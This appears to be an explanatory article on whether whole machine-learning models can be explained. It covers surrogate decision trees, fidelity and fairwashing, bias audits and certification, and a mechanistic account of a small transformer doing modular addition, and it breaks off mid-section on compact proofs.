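# Can a whole AI model be explained in understandable form? What explanations by class and by data slice show and miss

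## What it would mean to explain a whole model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Most of its methods explain one output at a time, such as why a bank's software refused an applicant or why a photograph got the label "horse". A harder aim is to explain a model as a whole, so that a person could know how it behaves on any input. Nobody has yet managed that for a large trained model. Researchers can explain parts of a model's behavior, such as how it handles one category or one group of inputs, and they use these explanations to look for unintended biases.

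### A model and its numbers

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines a model as a function that maps every possible input to an output. A bank's loan model maps figures about an applicant to "grant" or "refuse". An image classifier maps pixel brightness values to one of a fixed list of categories, or classes. A language model maps text to a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next.

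Engineers choose the general shape of such a function, and a training procedure sets the numbers in it, which are called parameters or weights. A modest image classifier has millions of them, and the largest language models have trillions. The procedure changes the parameters a little at a time so that the outputs move closer to the right answers in a collection of examples, the training data. Engineers keep a separate collection, the test data, to measure how well the finished model does on new examples.

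Most of these models are neural networks, and the basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. An invented loan model with a single neuron is enough to show the arithmetic. Let $I$ be an applicant's yearly income and $D$ their debts, both in thousands of euros, and let $Y$ be their years in the current job. The neuron computes

$$h = \max(0,\; D - I/2)$$

That is, it multiplies each of its inputs by a weight (1 for debt, −½ for income), adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. (Real neurons also add a learned constant, which engineers confusingly call a "bias"; it has nothing to do with unfairness.) The resulting number $h$ is the neuron's activation. The model then computes a score

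$$S = I + 5Y - 4h$$

and outputs "grant" if $S$ is at least 60.

Ana earns €60,000, has two years in the job and owes €10,000. Her debts are below half her income, so the activation is 0, her score is 70 and she gets the loan. Ben has the same income and the same two years in the job but owes €40,000. His activation is 10, which lowers his score by 40 points to 30, so he doesn't get the loan.

A real network has thousands or millions of neurons arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. For any one input, a layer's activations form a list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A "feature" is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of fur in a picture. A feature often corresponds to a direction in this space rather than to a single neuron.

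### From one decision to all of them

Explanations differ in how much of a model's behaviour they cover. For the invented loan model, four levels look like this:

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local | One output for one input | Ben's debts exceed half his income by €10,000, which cost him 40 points |
| Slice | Inputs that share some property | Among applicants who have only just started a job, nobody earning under €60,000 gets a loan |
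| Class | Inputs that get the same label | "Refuse" has two sources: income and time in the job add up to too little, or high debts pull an adequate score below 60 |
| Global | Every input | The two formulas and the threshold |

Local explanations come in several forms. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024), a study of what European law requires of explanations, also uses a loan example to distinguish them. An attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. Ben's debts score minus 40, and his two years of work score plus 10. For an image, each pixel or region gets a score, and the scores can be drawn over the picture as a heatmap. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the outcome, such as that Ben would have got the loan if his debts had been €32,500.

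The two middle levels overlap, but the model's outputs define a class, while whoever examines the model defines a data slice (also called a subpopulation or subgroup). The property that defines a slice need not be among the model's inputs, so an auditor can ask how the loan model treats women even if no column in the data records sex.

In principle, one can work from the bottom of the table to the top. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) describes understanding single cases first, then clusters of cases, then modules of the model, and finally the whole. The reverse is easy, since anyone who understands the whole model can explain each of its outputs. The survey notes that the goal of global methods is commonly relaxed to understanding a model up to the level of its modules.

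Explaining a whole model is hard partly because summaries lose information. In a partial dependence plot, an old and popular global method, the analyst sets one input to the same value for everybody in the data, records the average output, and repeats this for other values. A bank's model might add points for each extra year in a job when the applicant is an employee, but subtract points when the applicant is a seasonal worker. If the two effects are of similar size, the average line is flat and time in the job seems not to matter. The procedure also produces combinations that could hardly exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. To avoid the cancelling, Carrillo and colleagues describe drawing one line per applicant instead of the average, but this leaves the analyst with as many lines as applicants.

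### Three demands and why they conflict

A useful global explanation would need to match what the model does (fidelity), cover all inputs, and be short enough for a person to use. These requirements roughly correspond to correctness, completeness and compactness in the longer list of desirable properties from XAI research that Fresz and colleagues adopt for their legal analysis.

For some models, all three are easy to achieve at once. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. If the bank had used $S = I + 5Y - D$, the three weights (1, 5 and −1) would show how much each extra euro or year changes the score for Ana, Ben and every future applicant.

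Even with a single neuron, one list of weights can't describe the model for every applicant. An extra €1,000 of debt changes nothing for Ana, because her debts stay below half her income, but it lowers Ben's score by 4 points. An extra €1,000 of income raises Ana's score by 1 point and Ben's by 3, because in his case it also lowers the neuron's activation. So Ana's list of weights is (1, 5, 0) and Ben's is (3, 5, −4), and each list is correct only for its own applicant. One neuron that is either off or on gives two lists, which a person can still manage. Twenty such neurons allow up to 1,048,576 combinations, each with its own list. Many of those combinations will never occur, but nobody knows in advance which, and real networks have far more than twenty neurons.

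Rao states the conflict in general terms, treating the model $f$ and its explanation $g$ as functions from inputs to outputs, with $g$ the simpler one. The complexity $K$ of a function is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. If $K(g)$ is smaller than $K(f)$ by more than a fixed constant, then $g$ and $f$ give different outputs on at least one input. This is because if $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ could not be larger than $K(g)$.

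The theorem guarantees only one mismatch, which might fall on an input that no bank will ever see. The complexity $K$ is also different from the number of weights. A network with many weights may compute something that fits on one line, in which case a short and perfect explanation exists, though people may not be able to find it. There is no general procedure for computing $K$, so nobody can say beforehand whether a given network has such an explanation. Even if a short program exists, it may be unreadable.

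The location of the mismatches between an explanation and the model matters more than whether any exist. Rao distinguishes the expected error, an average over the inputs that occur in practice, from the worst-case error, the largest disagreement on any input. An explanation that agrees with the loan model for 99 applicants in 100 has a small expected error. But if the remaining applicants all come from one district, the explanation misses how the model treats them, which is exactly what an auditor would want to know.

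We can always make an explanation more faithful by making it longer. Rao uses a brute-force method to bound how long an explanation of a smoothly varying model has to be. It divides the range of each input into steps and lists the model's output for every combination. With ten steps per input, three inputs require 1,000 entries and twenty require $10^{20}$. This is only an upper limit, and a particular model may allow something much shorter, but it suggests why methods that work on small tables do not carry over to photographs. It is usually easier to give up coverage than to add length. Rao also shows that an explanation confined to one region of inputs can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate there, which is why local explanations are so common.

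An explanation can instead keep fidelity and coverage but give up brevity, as handing over a model's full formula would. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this kind of explanation after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the customer is entitled to an explanation that makes it possible to understand and challenge the decision. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that the court held that merely providing a complex mathematical formula, or a detailed description of every step, is not enough.

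### Finding a bias and ruling one out

A model has an unwanted bias, in the broad sense, if its output depends systematically on something its makers or users would reject. This includes unfair treatment of a group and spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the right label in the training data but have no real connection with it. For example, one image classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright notice on the photographs. Some definitions are narrower. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) defines bias as the unequal and hence discriminatory treatment of users or companies, according to datenschutz-notizen's *BSI white paper on bias in artificial intelligence*.

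Finding a bias in a model is very different from showing that it has none, and a partial explanation can be enough for the first. Suppose the bank's real model also receives postcodes, and an attribution for one refused applicant gives the postcode a large negative score. An auditor can change only the postcode and run the model again. If the refusal becomes an approval, the model's decision for this applicant does depend on the postcode, even if the attribution method is flawed. The auditor now knows what to investigate, but still has to find out how widely the dependence holds before calling it systematic.

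That check is necessary because explanation methods are sometimes wrong. SHAP and LIME, two popular methods, compute attributions from samples of inputs and outputs and do not guarantee that the result matches the model. Different methods also give conflicting results. *Erklärbare Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German-language white paper by Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues from August 2024, shows six heatmaps for the same model and the same picture of a butterfly, and some of them highlight different parts.

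The second claim is about all inputs, so no number of local explanations can establish it. Suppose the postcode decides the outcome for one applicant in a thousand. An auditor who draws 1,000 applicants at random and gets a correct explanation for each still has a 37% chance of seeing no such case ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$). A larger sample lowers that chance, but a bias that is rarer or depends on an unusual combination of inputs raises it.

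Fresz and colleagues argue in their legal paper that an explanation need not be complete to help find defects. Even a crude method that only flags the use of a protected attribute would help, and an unstable method can be run several times. Ruling defects out would require a correct global explanation, and they know of no method that can produce one for a black-box model with a feasible amount of computation. They expect explanations in the near future to be better at showing that defects are present than at ruling them out.

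### Why certifiers want global explanations

The second claim matters most in certification. A certifier confirms that a product meets a standard, usually by checking the manufacturer's documentation, and has to consider the whole product and every situation it may meet. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars, manufacturers identify dangerous situations and then handle two kinds of fault differently. They address systematic faults with stricter development methods, and for random faults they have to show that the probability of failure stays under a limit.

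Neural networks fit this scheme badly. An inspector can read the logic of ordinary software because a person wrote it, but nobody can trace a network's error back to a reason. Fresz and colleagues argue in the white paper that a network's errors would therefore have to count as random, and that the same lack of traceability makes it impossible to show that they stay under the limit. Networks are also harder to test, because software testers assume that a result for one data point carries over to similar ones, and with a network it is hard to tell which inputs count as similar. A complete global explanation would solve most of these problems, since the certifier could check the model's rules much as one checks code. European product safety law also gives a reason to seek such an explanation, although it requires reasonable measures and not absolute certainty.

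Researchers at two institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, a German organisation for applied research, interviewed 15 experts between January and March 2024 to find out whether explanation methods could fill the gap (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024, *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*). They recruited people from their own professional networks who knew both AI and certification and who were from Germany, Austria or Switzerland or lived there permanently. They left out two further interviews for lack of expertise. Five of the 15 participants do active research on explanation methods. The participants came from industry, testing and certification bodies, and applied research, including the inspection company TÜV SÜD and the credit bureau Experian.

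The experts agreed that complete global explanations would be ideal for assuring a model's safety, but regarded full assurance by this route as unrealistic. One saw no hope that such explanations would be developed. Another, with a background in neuroscience, argued that the only true explanation of a network is its entire calculation from input to output, and that anything shorter is a justification after the fact, like the reasons people give for intuitive decisions. Fresz and colleagues reply that an ideal method might still summarise the calculation correctly, for instance by using concepts that people understand. Some of the experts hoped that newer methods that work with concepts or with the internal mechanisms of networks could do something like this.

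The experts were more positive about using explanations to find biases, and several could point to cases. One had seen an explanation method expose a bias in a text application, and another had found errors in an image model. The white paper concludes that explanations can uncover biases but cannot guarantee that a model is free of them, which is the asymmetry described above. The experts disagreed about how useful this is to a certifier. One group expected little influence, either because other rules already apply or because the methods are not robust and complete enough. The other group, which included many who had used the methods successfully, wanted explanations as one piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification, with human inspectors still in charge. In the summary of the individual interviews, eight participants expected a medium impact on certification, six expected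 a low or low-to-medium impact, and one expected a higher than medium impact.

The interviewers spoke to only fifteen people, all from their own networks, and "unrealistic" is a judgement made in early 2024 about what methods will be able to do. Their agreement is still some evidence, because people who research explanation methods have good reason to be optimistic about them.

The BSI came to a similar view in January 2025. BSI's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) covers post-hoc methods, which explain a finished black-box model from the outside. It accepts that they help with discovery in research and with improving models in industry, but calls their secure and reliable use in assessments and consumer protection "questionable". Among the problems, according to a trade association's summary, Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), are that the methods disagree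 with each other and that explanations are easy to manipulate. Manipulation is a greater worry in an assessment than in a laboratory, because a manufacturer would like the evidence it gives an assessor to look good, while a developer debugging a model wants to know the truth. Two of the Fraunhofer interviewees pointed out that certifiers have no established procedure for checking whether the evidence they receive is correct.

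The BSI's objections apply to explanations added afterwards, not to models simple enough to read directly, such as a small decision tree. Several of the Fraunhofer experts recommended using such models wherever they perform well enough. Where they do not, a bank can keep its network and add a surrogate, a readable model trained to imitate the network's outputs. The surrogate shows one way of arriving at similar decisions, which may not be the network's way.

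## Copying a neural network into a decision tree

A surrogate has to take a form that people can read, and the classic choice is a decision tree, which sorts inputs with a series of tests. A bank's tree might first separate applicants who earn less than €30,000 from everyone else, then apply another test to each group, and so on until each applicant reaches a leaf, an end point with a decision attached. The tests on the path to a leaf explain one decision, and the whole tree explains the whole model.

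Researchers have extracted trees from neural networks since at least the mid-1990s. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained a tree to produce outputs similar to those of a network that classifies handwritten digits, but by a completely different method. They had given up on explaining such a network neuron by neuron, because each neuron's effect depends on all the others in its layer.

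### A tree with soft splits

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures, each 28 pixels wide and 28 high. A test on a single pixel says little about the shape of a digit, so each node of this tree uses the whole picture. The node has one weight per pixel, which together form a filter $w_i$, and a constant $b_i$. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight, adds everything up and turns the total into a probability of going right:

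$$p_i(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(x \cdot w_i + b_i)}}$$

If the exponent is −2, for example, the picture goes right with probability 0.88 and left with probability 0.12. $\beta$ makes the splits sharper. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path to it.

Each leaf holds a list of ten probabilities, one per digit, that is set during training and is then the same for every picture that reaches the leaf. This is why Frosst and Hinton call their model a "hierarchical mixture of bigots". The tree answers with the list at the most probable leaf, so explaining an answer from a tree of depth 8 takes only eight filters. Averaging over all leaves would be marginally more accurate, but explaining a single answer would then involve every filter in the tree.

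Soft splits also let the tree be trained like a network, by adjusting all the filters and leaves a little at a time. Training reduces the mismatch between each leaf's list and a target list, giving more weight to leaves that the picture is more likely to reach. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for nodes that send nearly everything to one side, because training otherwise tended to get stuck.

The imitation happens in the target. A true label only records that a picture shows a 3. The network's output might give 90% to "3" and 9% to "8", which also tells the tree that this particular 3 looks rather like an 8. Frosst and Hinton trained their tree on a mixture of the true labels and these output probabilities. They also tried the method on positions from the game Connect4, where the task is to predict the result, and on capital letters described by a few measurements. The table gives the accuracy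 on test data:

| Task | Network | Tree trained on true labels | Tree trained to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.21% | 94.45% | 96.76% |
| Connect4 | not given | 78.63% | 80.60% |
| Letters | 95.9% (several networks combined) | 78.0% | 81.0% |

Training the tree to imitate the network helped every time. On the digits, it closed about half of the gap between the tree and the network, though the tree still misclassified about four times as many pictures (3.24% against 0.79%). On the letters, it closed only 3 of the 18 percentage points between them.

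Some of the filters make sense to a person. In a smaller tree of depth 4, one node only has to separate 3s from 8s, and its filter picks out the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. The first filter of the Connect4 tree separates games with pieces at the edges from games with pieces in the centre. But the digit tree of depth 8 has 255 filters with 784 weights each, or about 200,000 weights, so reading the whole tree is much harder than reading one path.

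### What 97% fidelity leaves out

Accuracy compares a model with the true labels. Fidelity compares the copy with the original, and for classifiers it is usually the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer:

$$\text{fidelity}(c) = \frac{\text{number of inputs } x \text{ with } c(x) = b(x)}{\text{number of all inputs}}$$

where $b$ is the original and $c$ the copy. Frosst and Hinton do not report this figure, but their accuracies limit it. If the tree misreads every digit that the network misreads, and in the same way, the two disagree on 2.45% of the pictures. If they never misread the same digit, they disagree on 4.03%. So the fidelity is somewhere between 95.97% and 97.55%. For the letters it can't be higher than 85.1%.

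If a bank's model makes a million decisions, even a copy with 97% fidelity gives a different answer in 30,000 cases, and for those applicants it explains a decision that the bank never made. These cases may not be spread evenly. If they all belong to a group of 50,000 people, the copy is wrong for 60% of that group.

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how much these errors vary between groups. They trained a small decision tree to copy a network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. Among five racial groups, the one with the lowest fidelity was 11.5 percentage points below the tree's average. The gap was only about one point for trees that copied networks on three other datasets, which covered income, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. The group with the lowest fidelity wasn't always the smallest,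 and training the tree on equal numbers from each group did not reliably help.

If the copy's errors differ between groups, they can hide the bias an auditor is looking for. Suppose a network approves 60% of men and 50% of women, with equal numbers of each. The copy wrongly refuses 2% of the men and wrongly approves 4% of the women. Its fidelity is 97%, but it approves 58% of men and 54% of women, so the gap shrinks from ten points to four. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the copy misstates the gap by the difference between its average errors for the two groups, where errors in opposite directions within a group cancel.

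A company could also produce such a copy on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program that searches for short lists of if-then rules that agree with a model but look fairer than it is. They tested it on a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that predicted who earns more than $50,000 a year. The share of people predicted to earn that much differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. The program found a rule list that agreed with the forest for 90.8% of people but showed a difference of only 5.8 points. An auditor who saw only the rules and how often they agreed with the forest would underestimate the forest's bias.

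The few cases that a copy gets wrong may be the reason for using a network. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) studied networks that predict a quantity rather than a class. Copies with high fidelity often failed to reproduce the networks' advantage over simpler models, and several predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### Faithful copies grow large

A deeper tree can be more faithful, but each extra level can double the number of leaves. A tree of depth $d$ has up to $2^d$ leaves, so up to 256 at depth 8 and more than a million at depth 20. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that a tree with $2^d$ leaves can perfectly copy any model of $d$ yes-or-no inputs, because every possible input gets its own leaf. If each MNIST pixel were simply black or white, that tree would have about $10^{236}$ leaves. It is equivalent to Rao's brute-force table and, like the table, is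 only an upper limit.

Some models can be imitated by very small trees. In *DeforestVis* (2023), three trees with a single test each imitate one target model with more than 97% fidelity. More often, a more faithful copy has to be longer. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) compared four tree-building methods and found that fidelity rose with the number of leaves for all of them. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model wrote formulas to imitate 32 medical risk models without looking inside them. On average, its formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 95.9% for an analyst's formulas, but they had a median of 128 terms, compared with the analyst's 42. The copies of neural networks were the least faithful.

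Networks that classify text are even harder to copy briefly. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, extracted rules from a small network that sorted newsgroup posts into four topics. When the rules applied, they matched the network 95% of the time, but they caught only 69% of the cases. Combining these two figures into an F-score gives a fidelity of 0.80. The rules for posts about space were fairly simple, often a single telling word. A person can read but learn little from one of the electronics rules, which requires the word "used" to count in favour of the topic and eight other words, including "medication" and "people", to be absent.

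Another way to keep a copy short is to let it cover less. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a single global copy may smooth over regions where the model behaves differently, and describes combining several local copies instead. (Later sections cover a related idea, sorting many local explanations into clusters.) Soft splits seem to help here too. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fitted small copies around single inputs. As the original network became more complex, copies with soft splits stayed faithful, while linear copies and ordinary trees got much worse. But a local copy's score is also an average, taken over made-up inputs near the real one. In an experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), most of those made-up inputs lay some distance from the real one, where the copy fit better, so the score hid larger errors near the input the copy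 was supposed to explain.

### When the global question is easier

All this suggests that explaining one decision is easier than explaining all of them. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, compared the computing time that exact explanations require and found that it depends on the model and on the question. Their main question is about sufficient inputs. A set of inputs is sufficient for one decision if keeping those inputs as they are guarantees the decision, whatever values the other inputs take. It is globally sufficient if this holds for every possible applicant. The task is to find the smallest such set, for models with yes-or-no inputs:

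| Model | Smallest set for one decision | Smallest set for all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Fast | Hard |
| Decision tree | Hard | Fast |
| Neural network | Harder still | Hard |

"Fast" means the computing time grows moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the model. "Hard" means every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

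For trees and networks, the global question is easier because it has only one possible answer. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who has a permanent job or a guarantor. For an applicant with both, either one alone is sufficient. With more inputs, the number of such alternatives can grow exponentially, and a program may have to search through them for the smallest. Across all applicants, only the job and guarantor together are sufficient. A program can find this pair by starting with all the inputs and dropping, in any order, each one it doesn't need.

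In a linear model, multiplying an input's weight by its value gives that input's exact contribution to a single decision. This calculation can't explain the model as a whole, because a global guarantee has to hold for every combination of input values.

The global answer only lists the inputs that ever matter, without showing how the model uses them. For a network that classifies photographs, the list might well include nearly every pixel. But if the postcode is not on the list, an auditor knows that the model ignores postcodes for every possible applicant, although another input could still act as a stand-in for them. No sample of local explanations can establish that a model always ignores an input. A program can check this quickly for a tree. The check is hard for a network, but Bassan and colleagues note that existing verification software could attempt it with a number of runs proportional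 to the number of inputs.

The advantage doesn't extend to every global question. It is fast to check whether one input could flip a network's decision for a particular applicant, but hard to check whether it could do so for every applicant. The local and global versions are equally difficult when the question is how often a decision stays the same with only some inputs fixed.

A tree copy makes the postcode question easy to answer, but the answer applies to the original only if the auditor can prove that the two give the same output for every input. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that any random forest can be compiled into a single tree that behaves identically, but also that it is hard in general to decide whether a given tree and a given forest are equivalent. For neural networks,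 *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that produces a tree in polynomial time by using the network's internal structure as well as its outputs. The algorithm assumes that the network represents the paths of such a tree internally, which is not guaranteed.

### Using a readable model from the start

The bank could avoid these problems by using the tree to make its decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for doing this whenever the stakes are high. A copy that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary. Any other copy is wrong somewhere, and if it agrees 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong and the user doesn't know which.

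Rudin also objects that a copy can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history in the data. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found a similar problem when researchers use open language models as stand-ins for closed ones. A stand-in can match the closed model's predictions without matching its attributions.

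Rudin's evidence that readable models are good enough comes mostly from tables whose columns have clear meanings. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules predict arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. This is limited evidence against neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is a better test. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it, but readable models performed just as well, and one of them won a prize.

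Rudin suggests that such results occur because many different models often fit limited data with nearly the same accuracy, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. That is plausible for loan tables, but a particular task may have no simple model that is as accurate, and finding one can take a lot of computing and expert time.

The usual objection to readable models is that they lag behind neural networks on images and language. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, says that neural networks moved far ahead of older methods in object recognition and translation, and describes linear models and decision trees as less accurate. Even on MNIST, an easy task, the soft tree was less accurate than the network, and nobody has written a rule list that can hold a conversation like a modern language model.

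Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages on images, and proposes building readable parts into the networks. In one design, the last step compares parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. These networks were nearly as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. A person can follow the final comparison, but the many layers that compute the similarities are still an ordinary neural network. Other researchers train networks with so few connections that people can trace the computation itself.

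## A small network explained in full: modular addition

A tree copy imitates a network's answers without showing how the network computes them. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study the network itself and try to work out the procedure its weights carry out. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) does this for a small network that had learned modular addition.

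The task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. Clocks do the same with 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. There are only 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, and it eventually got almost all of the rest right.

The network is a transformer, the design behind modern language models, with a single layer and roughly 225,000 weights. For each of the two inputs, it looks up a list of 128 numbers that it learned in training. An attention step, which in a language model carries information from one word to another, combines the two lists. A layer of 512 neurons processes the result. A final set of weights turns the neurons' activations into a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

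The phrase "it adds modulo 113" describes what the network does on every input, and a computer can check all the pairs in a moment, but nobody knew how the network computed the answer. The mechanism matters because a larger network has too many inputs to check, so people need another reason to trust it on inputs they haven't tried.

### Adding by turning

Nanda and colleagues found that the network arranges the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles, again like a clock. It uses several circles, each with its own frequency $k$. On a circle with frequency $k$, going up by one means turning by

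$$w_k = 360^\circ \times \frac{k}{113}$$

With $k = 1$, the numbers are in their usual order around the circle. With $k = 14$, each step of 1 moves 44.6° around the circle, and counting from 0 to 112 goes around it 14 times.

The lists that the network looks up contain each number's position on each circle, in the form of a cosine and a sine. Let $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ be the angles of the inputs $a$ and $b$ on one circle. The attention step and the neurons combine the two positions according to two identities from school trigonometry:

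$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

This gives the position of the sum. The last set of weights compares it with the position of every possible answer $c$ by computing $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is 1 for the right answer and less for all others. The network then adds these values across all its circles.

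For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 modulo 113. On the circle with frequency 14, the number 100 is at 140.2° (after 12 full turns) and 50 is at 70.1°. Their cosines are −0.768 and 0.341, and their sines are 0.640 and 0.940. From these, the two identities give a cosine of about −0.864 and a sine of about −0.504 for the sum, which puts it at 210.3°, the same point as 37.

On this circle, 37 scores 1 and its neighbour 38 scores 0.71. But 45 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 44.6° come very close to a full turn. With only this circle, a tiny error could make the network choose 45 instead of 37. The network in the main experiment uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 35, eight steps end up almost opposite the starting point, so 45 scores −0.99 there. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, while the scores for other numbers largely cancel. If all five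 circles counted equally, 37 would score 5 in total and 45 only about 1.4.

### How good the evidence is

Some of the evidence comes from reading the weights. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the lists that the network looks up. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any real strength, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The last set of weights consists almost entirely of sines and cosines at the same five frequencies. A formula that adds up the five waves, with a fitted strength for each, accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

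A network can contain a pattern without using it, so they also tried ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what changes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse. Keeping those five and removing everything else in the scores cut its loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each built from sines and cosines at a single frequency, did not affect accuracy.

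The account also explains grokking, in which a network first memorises the training pairs and fails on all others, then much later quite suddenly gets the others right as well. Here that happened after about 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier stages of the network and measured how well it did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. From about pass 1,400, the network depended more and more on the five frequencies, although its test results hadn't yet improved. The jump came after pass 9,400, when the training procedure, which penalises large weights, removed the memorised answers. Understanding the mechanism thus let the researchers measure gradual progress that didn't show in the test results. They could do this only in hindsight, because the measures require knowing the final frequencies, and they can't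 predict when such a jump will come.

The explanation has gaps. A single-frequency formula does not fit the remaining 79 neurons well. More seriously, Nanda and colleagues showed which waves enter the neuron layer and which come out, but not how the neurons turn the input waves into the output waves. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, even though the task suited it unusually well. The researchers knew what the network was computing, and after finding the waves, they could recognise long-known mathematical identities.

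### The same answers by another method

Another network that adds correctly may use a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers to add modulo 59. When they replaced the attention step with a plain average, the networks still put the numbers on circles but no longer added angles, instead using the midpoint between the two numbers' positions.

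A clock face shows why this works. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4 (modulo 12), and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line from 2 to 8. Every sum has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line closest to the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza because the regions around the lines look like slices. They call the method of Nanda and colleagues the Clock.

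The Pizza has a weak spot. The numbers 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. Its scores contain an extra factor that shrinks towards zero for such pairs:

$$|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)| \cdot \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in one such network, this formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network was right only 33% of the time with one circle, and 91% with three. Different circles put different pairs opposite each other, so where one circle fails, another can still give the right answer.

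Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of the attention step and the width of the network, and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two methods. Networks with strong attention tended to use the Clock, which has to multiply its inputs, while those with weak attention tended to use the Pizza, which ordinary neurons can compute more easily. Many networks used neither method. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer networks used circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not work out. These shares come from a deliberately wide range of designs. When *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 under several learning rules, all of them qualified as Clocks on one of Zhong and colleagues' tests.

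How different the methods are depends on the level of description. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that they are all versions of one abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer down to a few candidates (37, 45 and some others in the example above), and together the circles leave only one. That may well be right, but an auditor would still want the finer description because it shows where a network is likely to fail. For example, a Pizza with too few circles makes mistakes on opposite pairs that a Clock doesn't make.

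### Turning an explanation into a proof

Ablations test whether an explanation holds on average. Under the stricter standard in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), a good explanation should help prove how accurate a network is without running it on every input.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, and the networks' accuracy was 99.92% on average. Each network is a transformer with a single attention step and no neuron layer. The attention step gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold for every increase of 1, so 50 gets roughly 40 times as much weight as 47. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to these weights, so its answer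 is nearly always the largest number.

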